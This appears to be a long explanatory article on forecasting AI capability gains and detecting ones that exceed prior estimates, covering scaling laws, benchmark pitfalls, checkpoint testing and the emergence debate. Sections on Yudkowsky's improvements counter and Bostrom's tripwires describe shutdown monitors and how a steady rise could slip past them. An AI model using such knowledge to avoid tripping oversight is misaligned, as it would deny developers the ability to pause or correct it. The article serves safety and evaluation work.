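# Detecting capability gains in learning systems that exceed prior estimates

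## What it means for a capability gain to exceed its estimate

A learning system is a computer program that acquires its behaviour from data and practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each new version usually does more than the last, and the people who build or test these systems usually have some expectation of how much more. A capability gain exceeds its estimate when the new version can do more than they expected. Developers choose safeguards to suit the abilities they expect, so a system that is stronger than expected may have safeguards that are too weak for it.

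### How a learning system gains capability

A language model consists of very many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this over enormous collections of text. The procedure contains no instructions about arithmetic, law or French, but the model gains skill in them because it helps predict text in which people calculate, argue cases or speak French. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that internet text records the products of human reasoning and recall, so a model that gets better at predicting this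 text also gets better at modelling those products.

Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts (for instance, by running the model's code or checking its answer to a sum), and training makes the rewarded kinds of behaviour more likely. These later stages are together called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements come increasingly from post-training. It also found that ability remains uneven, with models that excel at complex work still failing at simple tasks such as counting objects.

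Developers choose a model's design, data, objective and computing budget, but training sets the final values of its parameters, and developers cannot tell from those values what the model can do. For this reason *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) treats a capability as a matter of degree. Developers expect occasional mistakes from any model trained on examples, so they ask how often it fails at a given kind of task rather than treating one mistake as a defect. Error at next-word prediction falls smoothly as size, data and computation grow together, a relationship that researchers call a scaling law. But most people want to know whether a model can repair software or plan an experiment, which must be measured separately.

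### Capability, performance and propensity

Evaluators usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score records performance on one occasion, so it is only evidence of the system's capability, which is what it can do when someone runs it well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin: a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The definition does not require a machine to have intentions. Its conditional form is useful because a model can fail a test that it could have passed, either because the instructions were unclear or because it lacked a tool. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out an ability, which covers the prompting, the tools, any extra fine-tuning and the computing budget in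 a test.

Scores can also change without any change in capability. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones. The same model scores 60 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each, and 78 per cent on a test with four easy tasks for every hard one. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses this to distinguish two styles of evaluation. A report of raw performance shifts with the mix of difficulty, while a proper capability estimate should not. Kearns lists other sources of distortion, including wrong answer keys and contamination (test material in the training data). Even changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift results considerably.

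One remedy comes from psychometrics, the science of mental tests. Item response theory places the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each task on the same scale. In its common two-parameter form the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a the sharpness with which success gives way to failure as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. With a set to 1, a system two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. More ability never hurts.

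That last property fails for propensities, the systematic tendencies of a system. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a choice between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, but a system can miss it by being too reckless or too cautious, so success requires a level of risk aversion within a middle range. They therefore replaced the rising curve with a hill-shaped one, the product of a rising curve and a falling curve. When they pushed six families of models in either direction along scales of this kind, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and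 propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone.

A model can score higher than expected without becoming more capable. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question and no penalty for wrong answers. A model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and leaves the rest blank scores 60. If its successor knows just as much but guesses when it doesn't know the answer, it will score about 70. The ten-point gain is real and may matter to users, but it reflects a change of habit. Regulators have also begun to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to consider a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities.

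### What makes an estimate testable

"The next version will be much better at programming" is an expectation that almost no result could contradict. A prior estimate, in the sense that matters here, is a forecast of a capability, with a stated range, that someone writes down before the measurement. Compare: "The version that we train with ten times the present computing budget will solve between 52 and 64 per cent of these 500 programming tasks, with 90 per cent probability, at one attempt per task and with the same harness as last time." (A harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies tasks, tools and memory and records the answers.)

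The second forecast specifies the quantity to be measured, so nobody can switch afterwards to a more flattering or more alarming test. It also specifies a training budget, where a forecast of progress over time would use a date. Without a budget or a date, a forecast of 64 per cent will eventually come true for almost any line of systems that keeps improving. The range and its probability show how wrong the forecaster expects to be. A good forecaster's 90 per cent ranges should miss about one time in ten. If the misses are split evenly between results above and below the range, about one result in twenty will land above it even when nothing unusual has happened.

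The conditions of measurement are the easiest part to leave out. A model with a web browser, an hour of computation and ten attempts will often do better than the same model with one quick attempt, so a forecast for the second setup doesn't apply to a result from the first. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for risk assessment to cover the system architecture, the other software a provider may build the model into, and the computing resources available when it runs.

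The range often comes from a line fitted to the results of earlier versions, and two kinds of interval around that line are easily confused. Suppose the scores of nine successive versions of a system follow a line that rises by 4 points a version, from about 34 to about 66, with individual versions typically straying from it by 3 points. Extended one step further, the line gives 70 for the tenth version. On the usual assumptions that the trend is straight and the scatter around it is independent and normally distributed, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the line at that point runs from about 66 to 74. The 90 per cent prediction interval for the tenth version's score runs from about 63 to 77.

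The confidence interval is a range for the average score, given by the line, which nine scattered points fix only roughly. The prediction interval is the range in which a single new measurement should fall with the stated probability if the old pattern still holds. It is always wider because it allows for both the uncertainty about the line and the new version's own departure from it. If the tenth version scores 75, it lies outside the confidence interval but well within the prediction interval, so an evaluator who used the confidence interval would wrongly call the score surprising. With several hundred earlier versions, the confidence interval would shrink to almost nothing, but the prediction interval would still extend about 5 points either side of the line because individual versions would still scatter.

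### Three departures from the forecast

A result can break with a forecast in more than one way, and the same invented system shows how.

Suppose the tenth version scores 80, which is above its prediction interval, and the next two score 84 and 88. This is a level above the line, because the tenth version scored 10 points more than forecast and later scores stay 10 points above the old line, rising at the same 4 points a version as before.

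Now suppose instead that the pace doubles to 8 points a version. The tenth version scores 74, which is unremarkable. The eleventh scores 82, just above the expected range of about 67 to 81, and the twelfth scores 90, against a range of about 70 to 86. The change becomes apparent only over several versions. Likewise, a single score of 80 would not show whether the gain was a one-off jump or the start of a lasting acceleration. The distinction matters because after ten versions the one-off jump is still worth 10 points, while the doubled pace has put scores 40 points above the earlier trend.

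The third departure is a new kind of ability, for which nobody had drawn a trend line. Language models provide a close example. The Transformer, the design that practically all of them now use, was proposed by its inventors in 2017 for machine translation. Kearns calls the later growth of Transformer models unforeseen at that time. Within two years, researchers found that scaling up a model trained on internet text appeared to improve summarisation, sentiment analysis and other tasks as well. Even an excellent trend line for translation in 2017 would not have predicted those improvements. Sometimes such an ability appears abruptly as scale or training time grows, which researchers call emergence, but it can also develop gradually and go unnoticed because no one is testing for it. No prediction interval can catch it. A forecaster can write down in advance which tasks the next version should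 still fail, with a probability for each, and then run those tests too, but this works only for abilities that someone has thought of.

These departures have little to do with the size of the gain. If a developer multiplies the training budget by ten, forecasts a rise of 20 to 30 points and measures 25, the gain is large but expected. If the same developer ships a minor update, forecasts a change of no more than 1 point and measures 3, the gain is small but unexpected, and someone should find out what caused it. The expected 25-point gain may still be far more dangerous than the unexpected 3-point gain, because danger depends on the level the system has reached and how it is used, not on how accurate the forecast was.

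### Early proposals to pause after fast improvement

The worry that a system might improve faster than its makers had allowed for predates large language models. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described a hypothetical AI that rewrites its own code and might undergo a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise past human ability. He argued that when this becomes possible depends on the available computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting itself, not on its programmers' progress in giving it benevolent goals, so the work on goals could lag behind. He proposed that the AI temporarily hold back while the programmers caught up, which he called a "controlled ascent".

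For primitive systems, Yudkowsky described an "improvements counter" that counts each self-improvement, such as a new rule of thumb or a successful change to a setting. If the system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, then 50,000 within 24 hours should page the programmers and trigger a save and shutdown. The system checks the counter at every improvement, since a lot can happen in an hour. He then proposed a milder version that would count only improvements no programmer had yet validated, send a preliminary alert at 10,000, halt self-improvement at 50,000, and shut the system down only if the count went on to 51,000. He expected almost none of the alerts to signal a real takeoff, but thought it useful to have people present during any steep climb.

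This is a crude test of a gain against an expectation. It has a named quantity, a period and a threshold, but no probability, and the factor of fifty rests on judgement rather than on a measurement of how much ordinary days vary. A sudden burst would trigger it, but a lasting rise to 3,000 improvements a day would never trigger the 24-hour version, and would trigger the later one only if the programmers went about seventeen days without validating. Yudkowsky conceded that a count misses a takeoff that shows up only in the quality of the improvements, and he called the device a makeshift safeguard.

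Thirteen years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), generalized the idea as tripwires, which are diagnostic tests run on a system, possibly without its knowledge, with a mechanism that shuts it down if they detect danger. A reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, lists behaviour, ability and content as the things a tripwire could test. For ability, the category that covers capability gains, Bostrom suggested frequent automated tests, with a slowdown or pause if the system improved unexpectedly fast or its competence came close to the danger zone. Only the first condition requires a forecast, so Bostrom advised designers to codify how they expected the system to function and to set tripwires for violations of those expectations. He doubted that any tripwire would hold against a full superintelligence, and valued the method mainly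 as an extra precaution during development. He did not specify how far above expectation a rate of improvement must be to count as unexpectedly high.

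## Writing down a forecast before training

To write down what a new system should be able to do, as Bostrom advised, a developer needs evidence that costs less than the training run. This evidence can come from small models built with the same recipe, the scores of earlier models, and the judgement of people who follow the field. Researchers have checked forecasts based on all three against later results, and the errors have different causes.

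### From computing budget to loss

Developers are best at forecasting loss, a model's average error at predicting the next word of text it has not seen. Lower is better. They train a ladder of small models, each with a larger computing budget than the last, and fit the formula

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

to the results. C is the computing budget, usually counted in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations of training. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain after unlimited training because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the part that training can remove, and it shrinks by the same factor whenever the budget grows tenfold. If b is 0.1, ten times the computation removes about a fifth of it.

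The accuracy of the fit depends on the quality of the small runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted such laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. The result depended on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings (such as the size of each training step) that a developer chooses before training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit, and with 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

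Small models need careful tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A developer who does too little tuning will therefore tend to underestimate how well the smallest models can perform. That steepens the fitted curve, so the forecast for the large model may be too optimistic.

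Extrapolating too far is risky even with good tuning. The laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted held over roughly a tenfold increase in size. When they extended separate fits further, each based on 128 runs at every size, the estimates of E varied widely. In a comparison of two model designs, which one did better at very large scale depended on whether each had its own E or both shared one.

### From loss to a test score

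A second step converts the forecast loss into a test score, usually through an S-shaped curve:

S(L) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here g is the score from pure guessing, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets the steepness.

An invented case shows how the two steps interact. A developer trains three small models with budgets of 1, 10 and 100 units and fits L(C) = 1.80 + 1.2C^(−0.1). The planned model will have 100,000 units, a thousand times the largest of the three. From older models the developer has a curve for a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where g is 25 per cent, k is 20 and L₀ is 2.18. The two formulas together give these values:

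| Computing budget | Loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.75 | 25% |
| 100 | 2.56 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2.40 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2.28 | 34% |
| 100,000 | 2.18 | 63% |

All three small models score no better than guessing, so the forecast of 63 per cent depends entirely on the loss, and slightly different loss measurements would change it. The formula L(C) = 1.70 + 1.3C^(−0.0904) agrees with the developer's fit at 1 and 100 units and differs by about 0.002 at 10 units, a gap that noise between training runs could easily hide. At 100,000 units it gives a loss of 2.16 instead of 2.18, which raises the forecast score from 63 to 70 per cent.

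In the middle of the curve, each 0.01 drop in loss raises the score by nearly 4 points. If the final loss differed from the forecast by 0.05, an error of about 2 per cent, the model would score 80 if the loss was lower than forecast and 45 if it was higher. Around a loss of 2.40, the same error would change the score by less than 2 points. A developer can therefore forecast loss very well and still see a score 17 points above the estimate, with nothing unusual in the training run.

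The curve itself may also be wrong. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), it assumes that average loss is enough to predict every task and that scores follow a logistic curve as loss falls. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested whether computing budget or average loss determines a score. They trained two series of models with the same design and data sources but different proportions of web text, code and mathematics. Models with equal computing budgets scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. Publicly available models with equal loss also scored differently.

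Loss is a better guide when the data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues found that models with equal loss did about equally well on several simple tasks, regardless of which of the two designs they used. A developer who changes the data mix between the ladder and the final run therefore has much less basis for the second step. Ge and colleagues proposed weighting each word in the loss by its relevance to the ability in question. They report mean squared errors on the order of 0.001 on six benchmarks, or a typical miss of about 3 points.

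Even with the right data, the fitting can go wrong. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the S-shaped fit is sensitive to the fitting algorithm's starting values, and replaces the two steps with a single model based on item response theory. The gap in computation between the smaller models and the target also matters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two-step ladders that use roughly 1 per cent of the target model's computation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses a law that predicts success rate directly from computing budget. On the benchmark it tested, forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about 1 per cent of the target's budget, and became unreliable below that.

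### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public attempt to forecast a flagship model's performance. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, then used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code outside the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

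OpenAI also forecast an ability: writing short Python functions, as measured by a benchmark called HumanEval. For this it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and the relation

−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are positive constants. Zero has no logarithm, and a very low pass rate takes an enormous number of attempts to estimate. So OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how smaller models had done on them. It registered its forecasts before training ended, using only information from before training. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others did almost as well, but GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group.

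This is good evidence that a developer can forecast steady improvement on tasks that small models already sometimes solve. It is much weaker evidence about new abilities, since those would show up on the problems that OpenAI left out. The published account also gives no prediction interval, so readers cannot tell how large an error would have counted as a failed forecast.

In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether a bet was wise given the odds, when a good bet has lost or a bad one has won. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected this and other tasks because larger models did worse on them than smaller ones. GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors on Hindsight Neglect, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

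### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though a computer can mark them and every question has a fixed set of answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five families of models and twelve benchmarks to find where predictability is lost. They followed each question through the calculation that turns a model's output into a mark.

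Evaluators start with the log probability the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. They convert this to a probability and divide it by the total probability of the listed options to get the correct answer's share. They then award a mark if the correct answer has the largest share.

On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing budget for about 90 per cent of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced this proportion to 40 per cent, and converting the resulting shares to right-or-wrong marks reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

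To forecast whether a model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly, one must forecast how the probabilities of the particular wrong answers will change, as well as that of the correct answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong answers 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. It gets the mark because the correct answer has the highest probability. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04, twice as much, but gives one wrong answer 0.05, so it gets no mark. A forecaster who knew only how the correct answer's probability grows would have expected an improvement.

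Some researchers had hoped to avoid such problems by replacing right-or-wrong scoring with a smoother measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answers. They suggested fitting scaling laws to those probabilities as well. Their largest models had about 13 billion parameters, and their explanation covers only multiple-choice tests.

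### When the small models score near zero

On problems without multiple-choice options, small models often score close to zero, and scores near zero fit almost any curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100 per cent, but it scored 12 per cent.

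Forecasters can work around this in several ways. They can fit the forecast only to models that score above chance, which limits how small the smallest model can be. They can replace the score with the probability of the correct answer, but the score is what they want to forecast. Or they can let a weak model try each problem many times until it succeeds, which may take more compute than the forecast justifies.

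van Adrichem and colleagues instead gave the models help. In one version the model sees the opening part of a worked solution, and in another it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third version lets a stronger model influence the choice of each next word. With enough help even a weak model solves some problems, and the score rises smoothly as the help increases. The researchers fitted one S-shaped surface to model size and amount of help together, then read off the forecast for a large model with no help at all.

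They tested this on a series of models called Delphi, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9 per cent, while an ordinary fit to the same small models missed by 13 points. Over all the model families and benchmarks in the study, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

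The method needs a worked solution to every problem, so it cannot cover problems that nobody has solved. It also needs repeated training runs. On the Delphi ladder, the average error was 3.3 points with several runs at most of the budgets and 10.2 points with only the original run at each. Delphi was also the only purpose-built ladder among the five families. Still, hinting gives a developer a chance to forecast a rise from near zero, which a simple trend line misses. Forecasting when an ability will appear abruptly within a single training run is a separate problem.

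### Forecasts from earlier models

Outsiders cannot train a ladder of smaller versions of someone else's model, and developers no longer publish the computing budgets of most leading models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods that rely mostly on public records. Each method starts from either computing budget or release date. Some predict a benchmark score directly, while others first forecast a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score.

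They tried two such measures, Elo and PC-1. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. PC-1 is the first principal component of many benchmark scores, the single number that captures most of the variation among models. The researchers backtested each method on 38 models by fitting it to older models, forecasting newer ones and repeating this as the data grew. The table shows the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

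| Route to the score | Starting from computing budget | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An intermediate measure helped in three of the four cases. Release date was a better predictor than computing budget when the forecast went through Elo or PC-1, perhaps because a date also reflects improvements in method. But the test included few leading models, and some of its windows covered only two months, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

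Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast the performance of agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs real faults in software projects, they forecast 54 per cent for January 2026 with a simple harness and 87 per cent with the best available one. Their introduction gives 55 and 85 per cent, so anyone scoring the forecast would first have to decide which pair to use. The gap between the simple-harness and best-harness forecasts reflects elicitation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their simple harness scored about 33 per cent and the best public one scored 62.2 per cent.

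Neither number is a hard limit. If the backtest error of 9.5 points carries over to this benchmark, a best score in the high 70s would be an ordinary miss for the 87 per cent forecast. Any scoring must also allow for faulty test cases in the benchmark. The date forecasts were less precise. The researchers expected the best agents to reach 90 per cent around March 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, their interval for matching the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that few results could fall outside it and count as a surprise.

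They also warned that their data came mostly from models that had improved through larger pretraining runs. Newer models gained much of their strength by reasoning at length before answering, so the forecasts might be too low.

### A ceiling in place of a best guess

For detecting excessive gains, the highest plausible score may matter more than the most likely one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this upper limit directly. They used scores from thousands of models on six benchmarks to draw an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of models with a given pretraining budget should fall on or below. Because the models had undergone many kinds of post-training, the curve describes the scores developers have managed to reach with a given budget.

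To test the curves, they divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a boundary on one period and checked it on the next. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR), the share of new models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. An error of 2 points is large here, because only 2 per cent of models should be above the boundary and the error could double that share.

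The boundary moved in mathematics, where newer models exceeded the old one on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark more often than expected. A related estimate found that the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, the ceiling rose from 15 to 52 per cent. A developer who used an old ceiling in mathematics would have counted many gains as unexpected when they came from better methods across the whole field.

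Zhang and colleagues checked each ceiling only over computing budgets that both the older and newer models covered. Their results show how well a ceiling holds over time, but not whether it holds for budgets larger than any used before.

### How human forecasters have done

People can allow for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method, but their record is mixed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well overall. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*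 (2026) reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, which were MATH, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the reading test QuALITY.

Forecasts over a single year have not shown the same bias. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey about 2025 and finds that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue growth. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a participant who had registered predictions in December 2024 reported guessing somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The forecasts may have improved because a shorter horizon leaves less time for errors to compound, or because forecasters in 2024 had seen the earlier underestimates.

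The outcomes of more recent forecasts are not yet known. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports predictions of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The evaluation organisation METR tracks this figure, measuring each task by the time a human expert needs for it. From a baseline of 1.5 hours, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, or between one and about 1.2 doublings. The median forecast for when a model would complete tasks of eight hours or more was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. A model that reached this level in 2029 would therefore be ahead of the experts' forecast but behind the superforecasters'.

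A group's median forecast also leaves out much of the group's uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An evaluator who uses only the spread of the experts' central guesses as the range therefore omits about half the variance. If the forecasts are roughly normal, the full range is about 1.4 times as wide.

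AI models do not yet look like a substitute for human forecasters. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models about scientific advances that came after their training data ended. The models did about as well as a coin toss at predicting whether a given advance would happen, and always answering "no" would have done better. Their predicted dates were also too late, by averages of about 5 to 36 months. The questions covered published findings in eight sciences, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well models would forecast benchmark scores.

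### What a usable forecast contains

A developer with a ladder of small models can now put a range on the invented forecast of 63 per cent. Suppose that, judging by past fits, the loss will fall within 0.03 of its forecast nine times in ten. On the steep part of the curve, a loss error of 0.03 moves the predicted score by about 11 points. Suppose also that the S-shaped curve has predicted the scores of models left out of the fit to within 8 points nine times in ten. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of 11² + 8², or about 14, so the 90 per cent range for the score runs from about 49 to 77. Nearer the top of the curve, the range would be lopsided because the score has less room to rise than to fall.

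Besides this range, the exact test and its conditions, and the planned training budget, the written forecast should contain:

- the planned data mix, with a commitment to redo the forecast before any scores are known if the mix or the budget changes;
- the models behind the fit, the number of training runs at each size, the formula, and the ratio between the planned budget and the largest budget in the fit;
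- a forecast of the loss beside the forecast of the score, so that a miss can be traced to one step or the other;
- the method's errors in backtests;
- the forecasts of informed people, recorded separately where they disagree with the fitted curve;
- a list of tasks on which every small model scored zero, with a probability that the new model will solve each of them;
- the score above which the developer will treat the gain as unexpected;
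- the date of writing, in a copy that nobody can alter, with any later revision stored beside the original.

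## Watching for sudden gains during training

A forecast written before training describes the finished model, but a large run can last for months, and an ability may appear long before the run ends. A developer who notices the ability early can strengthen safeguards, restrict access to the unfinished model or pause the run.

### Testing saved copies of the model

While a model trains, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the parameters at that moment. Developers need these copies to restart after a hardware failure, but each one is also a working model that evaluators can load on other machines and benchmark while training continues.

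The interval between tests limits what they can detect, whatever interval a company's safety policy requires. Suppose evaluators test a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the parameters. An ability that appears at a random moment will go unnoticed for 500 steps on average, and for almost 1,000 at worst. If the ability takes 50 steps to develop fully, there is only a 1 in 20 chance that a test falls within those steps. Otherwise, one test shows no ability and the next shows it fully developed, so evaluators can't tell from the scores whether the change took 50 steps or 900.

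Much of the research on sudden gains uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Even so, a skill can develop largely between two checkpoints. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined how well five sets of Pythia models could copy repeated text. The skill was almost absent after 1.07 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or piece of a word) and strong at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. In OLMo-2, another open family, it appeared somewhere between the checkpoints at 1 billion and 21 billion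 tokens.

After a training run ends, evaluators can find a sudden gain without testing every checkpoint. Baherwani's team tested the middle checkpoint of the run, then the middle one of whichever half contained the gain, and so on, which takes about 8 tests instead of 154. Evaluators can't do this during a run because the later checkpoints don't exist yet. The method also assumes that a model keeps any ability it gains. That held for the tasks Baherwani's team checked, but Howe found that a Pythia model with 70 million parameters partly lost its copying mechanism late in training.

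### The dispute over emergence

Wide spacing between evaluations matters most when an ability grows suddenly, because evaluators can estimate gradual growth by drawing a line through the scores they have. The best-known evidence of sudden growth comes from finished models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

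On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. LaMDA models improved only at about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at 10^22 FLOP or below, but far better at 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Wei and colleagues' most instructive case for a forecaster is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. PaLM, a much larger model with the same general design, later scored above chance after about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The developers' explanation was reasonable, but more computation was enough. Wei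 and colleagues also warned that these thresholds are not fixed, because better data can produce the same ability in a smaller model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests use exact match, which gives a mark only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability p^L. For a 20-token answer this gives:

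| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.94 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

A small rise in per-token accuracy, from 0.90 to 0.98, lifts exact-match accuracy from about 12 to about 67 per cent. When per-token accuracy is low, exact-match scores barely show progress. At 0.70, the model gets about one answer in 1,250 entirely right, so a 100-question test will usually give a score of zero.

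Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept exact match but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although the errors are not really independent.

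They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples of emergence. More than 92 per cent of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules, exact match or an all-or-nothing mark for multiple choice. Finally, they used a harsh enough measure to produce apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

### What the choice of measure leaves unexplained

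The reply accounts well for long answers with all-or-nothing marking, and arithmetic is the clearest example. It helps less with forecasting an all-or-nothing result, such as whether a program runs. In principle the forecaster could predict the smooth measure and convert it, but the conversion can fail. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a BIG-Bench task in which models unscramble the letters of a word. On that task, token edit distance tracked exact-match accuracy poorly, and models sometimes had a better edit distance on harder questions than on easier ones.

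Scores can also jump when answers are short or scoring is lenient. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but also that jumps occur in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks, including French–English translation and modular arithmetic, in which scores rose sharply even with partial credit.

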